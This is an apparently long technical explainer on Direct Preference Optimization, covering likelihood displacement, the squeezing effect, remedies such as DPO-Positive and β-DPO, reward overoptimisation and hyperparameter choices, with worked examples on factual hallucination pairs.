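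The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over what the policy writes, so it barely changes when an already rare response becomes rarer. Their comparison with reinforcement learning is therefore only partly right, because they say the penalty should keep the policy near the reference model on both responses. In the Canberra example, moving all the probability to Canberra gives a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats, and this is almost the same whether Sydney ends at one in a thousand or one in a billion. In DPO, reducing Sydney's probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion adds 13.8 nats to the gap and lowers the loss further. DPO therefore continues to reward this reduction, while reinforcement learning with finite rewards provides little incentive for it.

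MinorDPO bounds the margin because a probability cannot exceed 1. Canberra started at a probability of 0.30, so its log-ratio can be at most 1.2 nats. At β = 0.1, the margin is therefore at most 0.12, and the gradient weight never falls below 0.47. For a short answer, this makes the method much like supervised finetuning on the correct response, and β affects little besides step size.

Xie and colleagues justify the weaker penalty by noting that a dispreferred response is not necessarily wrong. This justification applies less well to hallucinated answers, which usually are wrong. In case B, the direct pressure against Sydney ends as soon as its probability falls below its starting value of 0.90. Any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of Canberra, which started at 0.01.

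## How the margin can grow while the correct answer becomes less likely

MinorDPO weakens the push on the hallucinated answer because that push can also make the correct answer less probable. When the correct answer becomes less probable, the DPO loss doesn't necessarily rise, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The table compares two invented training runs that start from case A, where the reference model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.60.

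| | Start | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| All other answers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Log-ratio of Canberra | 0 | 0.92 | −1.10 |
| Log-ratio of Sydney | 0 | −1.39 | −3.40 |
| Log-ratio gap (nats) | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

In run 2, Canberra loses two thirds of its probability, and answers outside the pair end up with 0.88 of the total. The run still counts as a success under reward accuracy, and also under ranking accuracy because Canberra is five times as likely as Sydney. In a training log, the warning sign would be the average reward of the preferred responses, which is −0.11 here.

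Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If most of the 0.88 went to "It's Canberra", the model would be right more often than before, but if it went to Melbourne, the model would have replaced one false answer with another.

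A factual question has few correct answers and many false ones, so making the preferred response less likely can do more harm there than in a request for a poem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several teams have found that DPO lowers scores.

### How one answer can pull down another

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the inner product of the two vectors is the token's score. The softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities.

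A DPO step on one-word answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of Canberra's unembedding minus Sydney's, which changes the score of every token. If each score could change independently, the step would raise Canberra's score, lower Sydney's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so Canberra would always become more probable.

Suppose the vectors have two features. Canberra and Sydney have the same value on the first, "Australian city", so subtracting one vector from the other removes it. On the second, perhaps "famous place", Canberra has a value of 1, Sydney 2 and the other answers −0.42. Moving the hidden embedding against this second feature lowers Sydney's score most, but it also lowers Canberra's and raises the other answers' scores.

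| Log-ratio gap (nats) | Canberra | Sydney | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Canberra's probability rises at first, because Sydney loses so much, and then falls as probability shifts to the other answers. A developer who stopped training early would see no displacement. The example leaves out changes to the unembeddings during training, which would tend to raise Canberra's probability.

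Razin and colleagues derived the general condition for one-token responses. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{w}, W_{l} \rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,\, l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z,\, W_{w} - W_{l} \rangle,$$

where $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ are the unembeddings of the preferred token, the dispreferred token and any other token. The first term is large when the two answers are similar. The second is large when probable third answers lie in the direction of the difference between them. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, which is a simplification.

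To test this, they trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to show whether it agreed. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. The table gives four of the results, each averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred and dispreferred token | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained most |
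|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, and "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes", but some of it went to the opposite answer when the tokens meant nearly the same thing. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of their shared negation, and what remains may point towards "Yes". The same happened without supervised finetuning, and with IPO instead of DPO. Canberra and Sydney are different answers with a lot in common, and it's unclear from these experiments which pattern such a pair would follow.

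### Similar responses of many tokens

Shared parameters also matter in longer responses, where a correct and a hallucinated response may continue with identical text after an edited word. DPO pushes the probability of those later tokens up in the correct response and down in the hallucinated one. Because the hidden embeddings at matching positions are almost the same, these updates interfere, and the correct response may become less likely.

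Pal and colleagues, who described the problem in *Smaug* (2024), suggested that pairs with a low edit distance cause it, meaning pairs where a few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues proposed a measure based on the model's own vectors instead. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $s_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

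$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \lVert s_w \rVert^2.$$

They computed the score for every pair in two public preference datasets, took sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained models on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred responses much less probable, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more probable. Edit distance did not predict displacement.

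That result is evidence against edit distance on ordinary preference data, where two answers usually differ throughout. We can infer less from it about pairs that differ by one date. Two identical responses have a CHES score of exactly zero, which is also the highest possible score when the vectors $s_w$ and $s_l$ have the same norm. A factual pair made by changing one word should therefore score close to that maximum, so the two explanations mostly agree on such pairs.

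The score also rises with the length of the dispreferred response, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products. A pair may therefore be at risk just because the hallucinated answer is much longer than the correct one.

More training data can make displacement worse. One cause is that the same response may be preferred for some prompts and rejected for others, as "I don't know" is in any dataset used to teach a model when to abstain.

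### When both responses are refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* shows that DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when it is trained to prefer refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each request and preferred refusals to answers that complied. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama 3 8B Instruct refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For Gemma 2B IT it fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusals on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts.

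No pair ranked compliance above refusal. The models had learned to favour one refusal over another, but both refusals became less likely, and some of the probability they lost went to compliant answers. Refusals dropped when the models were trained only on pairs with two refusals, and also when they were trained only on pairs with two compliant answers.

Factual datasets can have the same structure. Tian and colleagues paired any two biographies whose accuracy scores differed, which would include pairs where both were almost entirely correct. By analogy, training on such a pair could make both biographies less likely and some less accurate biography more likely. However, after training on the pairs scored against Wikipedia, their model wrote biographies with more correct claims, so any displacement that occurred was not catastrophic overall.

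### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a different way that the preferred response becomes less likely. When training lowers the probability of one token, the softmax function redistributes the lost probability, mostly to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

The table shows a single large training step that lowers the probability of one of four possible tokens. In the middle column that token is D, which was already unlikely, and in the last column it is A, the most likely token.

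| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D lowers D's probability by less than 0.01, but B and C lose almost half their probability. A gains all the probability that the others lose. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the others.

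In DPO, the upward push on the preferred token cancels this effect at the position where the two responses first differ, because it acts on the same scores as the downward push on the dispreferred token. After that position, the responses no longer share the same preceding text, so the dispreferred tokens are pushed down with no matching upward push. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act together. Responses written by a person or another model are the most susceptible to the effect, because many of their tokens are improbable under the policy.

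Researchers tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. During DPO, the log-probabilities fell for both responses in each pair, for versions rephrased by ChatGPT, and for unrelated text. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Most developers would make fewer passes, so the size of this change doesn't indicate how large it would be in an ordinary run.

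If a model's most likely continuation is false, squeezing makes it even more likely, which would fit the confident factual errors that *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) associates with DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in vision-language models and links it to dispreferred responses that the model already separates easily from the preferred ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where errors grow quickly when training lowers a response's probability.

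One implication is that developers should sample both responses from the model they are training. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that pairs from Llama itself improved its accuracy more than pairs from InternLM2 did. But the refusal experiment also used the model's own responses, and displacement was still severe. Sampling from the model reduces squeezing but does not remove the interference between similar responses.

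Ren and Sutherland propose supervised finetuning on both responses before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower its probability. Before DPO, the model prepared this way won 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude. They justify the method by noting that both responses are often reasonably good. When the dispreferred response is a hallucination, however, the method would train the model to state falsehoods and rely on DPO to undo that training.

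### Protecting the preferred response

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the objective in terms of implicit rewards. In the notation used here, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

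In run 1 the penalty is zero and the loss is unchanged. In run 2, with λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.55, which lowers the margin from 0.23 to −0.32 and raises the loss from 0.585 to 0.865, well above its starting value. Any λ above 2.1 leaves run 2 with a higher loss than it had before training. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used λ values from 5 to 500.

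*Rethinking DPO* objects that the loss can still approach its minimum as the probability of the dispreferred response falls towards zero, and that the penalty matters only when the probability of the preferred response is close to zero. The arithmetic supports the first objection. With λ = 5, if the probability of Canberra stays at 0.10, the loss still falls below its starting value once the probability of Sydney drops below 0.0008. Whether the second objection holds depends on λ, since in run 2 the penalty already outweighs the gap when the probability of Canberra is 0.10.

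A simpler method adds the supervised finetuning loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Here run 2 is no longer worthwhile at any α above about 0.1. The DPO-Positive penalty disappears once the preferred response returns to its starting probability, but the supervised term keeps raising that probability and does not weaken as the margin grows. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes contrastive preference optimisation, a version from machine translation that sets α to 1 and drops the reference model. At β = 0.1, its supervised push on the preferred response is at least ten times as strong as its push on the dispreferred one, so training with such settings is mostly supervised finetuning.

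That matters for hallucination because the FLAME experiments suggest that training a model to imitate facts it hasn't learned can make it hallucinate more. Ren and Sutherland also found that ordinary supervised finetuning on a response to one question raised the probability of that response as an answer to unrelated questions. They offer this as a possible explanation for some hallucinations.

Other methods also try to keep the preferred response from becoming less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes Cal-DPO, which does this by pulling the implicit rewards towards the true ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance.

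*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a few tokens with very large drops in probability account for much of the displacement. Its regularising term kept the preferred responses' probability roughly steady during DPO, mainly by changing the lowest token rewards. This matters when reading a training log, because the same fall in a response's log-probability can come from many small changes or one large one. For example, a 200-token biography loses about 10 nats if every token becomes 5 per cent less probable, which is barely noticeable in the model's output, or if one token falls from 0.5 to 0.00002, which may remove a correct date.

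### Removing pairs, or most of their tokens

Razin and colleagues preferred to change the data, ranking the refusal pairs by a length-adjusted CHES score and training on only the lowest-scoring 5 per cent. Both this filtering and adding a supervised loss prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

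Discarding 85 per cent or more of a dataset wastes a lot of work when a checker has verified every claim in it. The filter would also tend to reject edited pairs, although their labels are the clearest. Evidence that such pairs do harm is mixed. RLHF-V reduced hallucinations with them, but plain DPO did worst in the MinorDPO experiments on near-identical solutions.

A more targeted approach keeps the pair but trains only on the token where the two responses first differ. Li (2026), in *Aligning Where It Matters*, developed it for recommendation models that represent each item as a short code, in which the early tokens carry most of the meaning. Applied to text, with $t$ as the first position where the responses differ, the margin would be

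$$m_{\text{first}} = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{<t})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

Li shows that under ordinary DPO the later tokens can interfere with this decision by adding to the margin and changing the direction of the gradient. The same can happen in a sentence. Suppose the hallucinated answer is "Sydney, a harbour city". If the probability of "harbour" after "Sydney, a" falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the log-probability gap between the correct and hallucinated answers grows by 4.6 nats, but the model still names Sydney as often as before. Training only on the first token where the two answers differ prevents this.

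It is less certain how much else carries over from Li's method, which trains only at the first token where two responses differ. Li tested it on two recommendation datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand-1K, where a token's position in the code indicates its importance. In ordinary text, the first difference may have nothing to do with accuracy, as when one sampled biography says "She" where another says "Mary". The method suits pairs with a single edit, but in pairs with several it would ignore every correction after the first. It also guarantees only that the margin increases at the token it trains on, but the preferred token can still become less likely. In Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments, which in effect trained at the first difference, the preferred token's probability fell by up to 0.96.

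Less drastic versions for text keep more of the response. *TD-DPO* (2026), written for dialogue about autism therapy, builds pairs of responses that differ in a few key tokens and weights those tokens separately from the shared ones. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes which tokens count towards the margin.

### When the preferred response ought to fall

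The original objective sometimes requires the preferred response's probability to fall. Suppose a model can write three biographies of the same person, each with a probability of one third. Each biography's reward is the share of its claims that are correct, and the three rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives the biographies probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the dataset contains only a comparison of the second and third, the second is the preferred response, but its probability should still fall from 0.33 to 0.12.

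By the same formula, the best policy never makes the highest-reward response less probable than it is under the reference model, so a fall in that response's probability must be a mistake. This is because $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and so cannot exceed $e^{r/\beta}$ for the highest reward. If the reward is accuracy, the probability of Canberra should not fall, whatever the value of β. DPO can still lower it because the preference pair does not include Melbourne.

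Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison by a different Li, in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests. The correction makes small gains hard to detect, so the result doesn't show that the variants are useless. An average over general tasks could also hide a loss on questions with one right answer.

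For short factual answers, a developer can check whether the correct answer has become less likely by adding up the probabilities of all its correct wordings before and after training. If "Canberra" falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while "It's Canberra" rises from 0.05 to 0.80, the total increases from 0.35 to 0.90. Biographies have too many possible wordings to add up, so a developer can instead sample new responses and count their correct and incorrect claims.

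## How β and other settings affect training stability

A DPO run can lower its loss steadily and still produce a worse model, so the loss alone does not show whether training is stable. Developers can look for five signs of instability:

- sudden spikes in the loss or the size of the gradient
- reward margins that keep growing after the model's answers have stopped improving
- a KL divergence from the reference model that keeps rising
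- repetitive, overlong or malformed output
- task scores that fall while the implicit reward rises

A small β makes several of these problems more likely, but the learning rate, training length and preference pairs can matter as much.

### Quality can peak early in training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the last of these signs before DPO existed. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label training data for a second reward model, then tracked the gold score while optimising against the second model. Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward can lower the true one, which researchers call overoptimisation.

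DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used 92,000 preference pairs, seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The SLiC loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

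As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs of the largest model did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data (roughly 180 updates). After that, the win rate declined while the divergence kept growing. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the KL distance in DPO as static because β sets it. β does set the distance for the optimal policy, but in these runs the distance also depended on when training stopped.

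With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted quality with a formula from the earlier work on reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between settings, and quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. This curve had half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. However, a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as this curve, so the evidence is stronger for a peak than for this formula.

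Model size changed the effect of β. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its reference and started getting worse almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A β chosen on a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

Neither the loss nor the reward accuracy identified the best DPO models. Neither measures how much probability has moved to responses outside the preference pairs, as in the two invented Canberra runs. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, training moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

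A fall in the preferred responses' implicit reward was not always a bad sign. The win rate improved during the early part of that fall and declined later. If supervised finetuning has made the reference model imitate the preferred responses closely, their average log-ratio is approximately

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves at all. This approximation is poor for factual pairs whose preferred answers the reference model rarely gives.

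### The best β depends on the pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the right β also depends on how much the two responses differ in quality. For low-gap pairs, they used about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose paired responses are often similar in quality. To make high-gap pairs, they kept the preferred responses and replaced the others with output from a finetuned Pythia 2.8B model.

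On low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42 to 33 per cent. On high-gap pairs, a larger β tended to help. Wu and colleagues suggest that low-gap pairs contain useful information that a small β lets the model learn, while high-gap pairs encourage overfitting. But the two responses in a high-gap pair also came from different sources, so the model may instead have learned to recognise the source, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

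It is also unclear how to apply this to factual pairs. Two sentences that differ only in a date are very similar in wording, but only one is correct, so a developer cannot choose β just by calling the pair low-gap.

Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch, the group of pairs that contributes to one update. Let $\beta_0$ be the starting value, usually 0.1, and $\bar{M}$ the batch's average reward margin, calculated with $\beta_0$. The batch then uses

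$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big],$$

where $M_0$ is a running average of earlier batches and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In their tests, values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.0 usually worked best. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $M_0 = 0.5$, a batch with an average margin of 1.0 gets a β of 0.13, and one with an average of 0 gets 0.07.

Before calculating β, the method drops a fifth of the batch by weighted random sampling. The weights follow a bell curve centred on $M_0$, so a pair two standard deviations away has about 14 per cent of the weight of a typical pair. This removes many pairs with very large margins, from which the model learns little, and many pairs with very negative margins, which may be mislabelled. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5 per cent with ordinary DPO, 55.2 with the β adjustment alone, 53.4 with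 filtering alone and 57.1 with both.

The researchers also tried giving every pair its own β. The table shows the win rates when they mixed the two kinds of pair.

| Share of high-gap pairs | Fixed β | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Wu and colleagues found that adjusting β for each pair spread the margins further apart, which they attribute to extreme values of β on outlying pairs. This could happen because the formula can make β negative. With the same settings as before, a pair with a margin of −2 gets a β of −0.05. A negative β reverses the loss, so training favours the dispreferred response, which lowers the margin further and makes β more negative. Averaging makes this much less likely, because the mean margin of 64 independent pairs has only an eighth of the standard deviation of a single pair's margin.

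When the share of high-gap pairs rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the win rate with a fixed β dropped by 19 points. Setting β per batch recovered only 6 of those points, so the composition of the dataset mattered more than the method of setting β.

### Adjusting each pair with a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, returned to per-pair adjustment but kept β fixed and weighted each pair's loss instead. The method first trains a separate reward model on the same preferences. Let $g$ be the difference between its scores for the preferred and dispreferred responses. The loss for one pair is

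$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w(g)\,\log \sigma(m), \qquad w(g) = \frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)}.$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when the two scores are close and below 1 when they are far apart, so the method aims for larger margins on close pairs and smaller ones on obvious pairs. Because the reward model is frozen, a growing policy margin cannot change the weight, which avoids the feedback described above.

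Suppose $g = 1$ and $c = 4$. A label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.34, and a label that disagrees gets 0.07. If people choose each response as often as the reward model predicts, the best margin rises from 1 to 4, mostly because the labels that disagree get so little weight.

This weighting has much less effect on a factual pair in which the correct answer is always preferred. If the reward model agrees with the label, the weight is at most 2, and there is still no finite margin that minimises the weighted loss.

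Rho tested the method on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5 7B. Gemini 3 Flash judged each comparison in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The method's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 per cent against DPO and 2 to 11 per cent against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature.

Most of the improvement came from giving more weight to close pairs. Against the original Qwen model, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 per cent. Reducing the weight of obvious pairs raised this to 48 to 52 per cent, while increasing only the weight of close pairs raised it to 80 to 83 per cent. The best results depended on tuning. With β fixed at 0.1, raising the largest allowed coefficient from 2 to 6 increased the net win rate from 39 to 59 per cent. Rho acknowledges that these results come from one model family and one task.

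Rho also ran a stress test that reversed 30 per cent of the labels, on pairs where the reward model gave the two responses very different scores. The test turned off gradient clipping, which normally limits the size of an update. Without a cap, the weight on a reversed pair can be very large, and at $g = -10$ and $c = 0.2$ it would be about 2,600. Gradients in the uncapped version spiked by orders of magnitude. The full method sets the weight to 1 for such pairs, and its gradients stayed close to those of ordinary DPO.

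Ordinary DPO passed this test because a pair's gradient with respect to its log-ratio gap cannot exceed β. The model still learned the wrong preferences from the reversed labels, so smooth gradients do not show that the labels are correct.

### When the implicit reward rises and accuracy falls

Database queries offer a clearer test than summaries because a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They sampled queries from each finetuned model, ran them, and paired correct queries with incorrect ones. This gave roughly 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model, which they used for eight passes of DPO.

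When the responses contained only the final query, DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy peaked and then dropped, while the average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising. After DPO, 19.6 per cent of its queries failed to run, up from 2.0 per cent, and the average query was 27 per cent longer. In one example, the model assigned a very high implicit reward to a wrong token that did not appear in the training data.

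Liu and colleagues interpret the rising reward as the model mistakenly judging its output to be improving. A simpler explanation is that the model is moving further from the reference model. The implicit reward, averaged over the model's own responses, equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises with that divergence whether the model's queries are getting better or worse. The declining accuracy shows that the later movement was harmful.

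Changing β had little effect on this model. The table gives its accuracy on 1,534 test questions, with and without written reasoning before the query.

| Responses | Before DPO | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 58.8% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| Reasoning, then query | 57.4% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

The query-only model's best and worst scores across three values of β differ by only 1.4 points, or about 21 questions, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues call the model highly sensitive to β, but a more cautious reading is that no value produced a clear gain. Adding a supervised loss on the correct query gave 60.0 per cent, slightly better than any of the three β values alone.

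Adding written reasoning to the training data helped far more. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step solutions for supervised finetuning, and the finetuned model then produced its own solutions for the DPO pairs. With these pairs, DPO raised accuracy by more than 4 points at every β, and the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did. The share of queries that failed to run fell from 7.6 to 5.1 per cent.

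The reason for the gain is less certain, because the average training response also grew from 44 to 404 tokens and the supervised data contained 16 solutions per question instead of one. The gain does not seem to depend on a strong model writing the reasoning, since DPO still raised accuracy from 40.9 to 59.1 per cent with solutions from the much weaker Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Learning rate, passes and batch size

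The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. Lambert recalls that DPO became popular only after developers found suitable data and "surprisingly low learning rates". A common value is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, often 10 to 60 times lower than in supervised finetuning. Rates are higher with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, and Rho used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with it.

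*3D-Properties* (2024) describes β as the most sensitive setting in DPO, ahead of the learning rate. Such a ranking depends on the values tested, and the two settings interact. In the MinorDPO experiments, ordinary DPO produced repeated tokens when a small β was combined with the higher learning rate. Testing one setting at a time could miss this interaction.

Some researchers therefore search β and the learning rate together. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses grids of the two on Qwen3 models, with the other main settings fixed. Chen and colleagues tried β from 0.01 to 10 with learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ and several batch sizes on their smaller models. For much of their analysis, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The overoptimisation results suggest choosing the checkpoint for a production model by task score instead.

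The number of passes can be a misleading measure of how long a run is. The number of updates is

$$\frac{\text{pairs} \times \text{passes}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

One Qwen2.5 7B run in the SQL study had 1,546 pairs, so eight passes with a batch size of 64 took only about 190 updates. A single pass in the summarisation study took about 720 updates. Repeated passes still add the risk of memorisation.

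Halving the batch size while keeping the learning rate and number of passes over the data fixed doubles the number of updates and makes each one noisier. A developer who compares batch sizes this way is also comparing different numbers of updates. The comparison is fairer if the developer tunes the learning rate for each batch size and reports results at several points in each run.

### Response length and averaged losses

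Some variants of DPO divide each response's summed log-ratio by its length, so the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{avg}} = \beta\left[\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens, β = 5 in this formula gives the same margin as β = 0.025 in the standard loss. If their lengths differ, no single conversion works.

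With an unsuitable β, the gradient may not shrink as it usually does when the model learns the preference. If β = 0.1 and log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, a predicted preference of 0.9 requires the policy-to-reference log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to differ by an average of 22 nats per token. The loss therefore stays near 0.693 and the gradient weight near one half, even if the policy has moved a long way. Adam largely cancels the small scale of the gradient, so updates can remain almost full size.

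*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO, a loss that averages log-probabilities and has no reference model, collapsed when trained with β = 0.1 for three passes. The successful runs used β = 2.5 and a single pass, so the larger β may not be the only reason they worked. For ordinary DPO, which sums log-probabilities, the same study used β = 0.5 on summaries and 0.05 on dialogue, so a value chosen for one task may not suit another.

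Averaging also makes the effect of a factual correction depend on response length. Suppose two responses differ by one word, which contributes 5 nats to the gap. In the standard loss with β = 0.1, that word adds 0.5 to the margin at any length. In an averaged loss with β = 5, it adds 2.5 in a 10-token answer but only 0.125 in a 200-token biography.

*Tulu 3* (2024) tested ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-averaged DPO, and only length-averaged DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. This result supports length averaging for general chat, where responses vary greatly in length, but it is weaker evidence for using the method on pairs of long factual answers that differ by one detail.

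In summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a length penalty changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but did not prevent overoptimisation, and the win rate still eventually fell. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. Increasing β may therefore leave a length bias in place.

### Changing the reference model

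The original DPO paper and Thinking Machines both recommend starting with a model that already produces text similar to the preference data. Otherwise, some of the early change in the margins may come from the model learning a new format.

Some developers update the reference model during training or replace it with the latest policy between rounds. This returns every margin to zero and every gradient weight to one half, so pairs that had nearly stopped contributing start to push again. The best-policy formula shows the cumulative effect. If each of $k$ rounds reaches its optimum for the same reward $r$, the final policy is

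$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If developers update the reference model between rounds, two rounds at β = 0.1 permit as much movement from the original model as one round at β = 0.05. The logged margins measure only the change since the reference model was last updated, so measuring total drift requires keeping a copy of the original one.

### Fresh and stored responses

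As training changes the model, the stored pairs may stop resembling what it writes, and the loss then does little to control new errors. Online versions of DPO sample new answers during training and label them. This takes more work but lets the developer correct errors as they appear.

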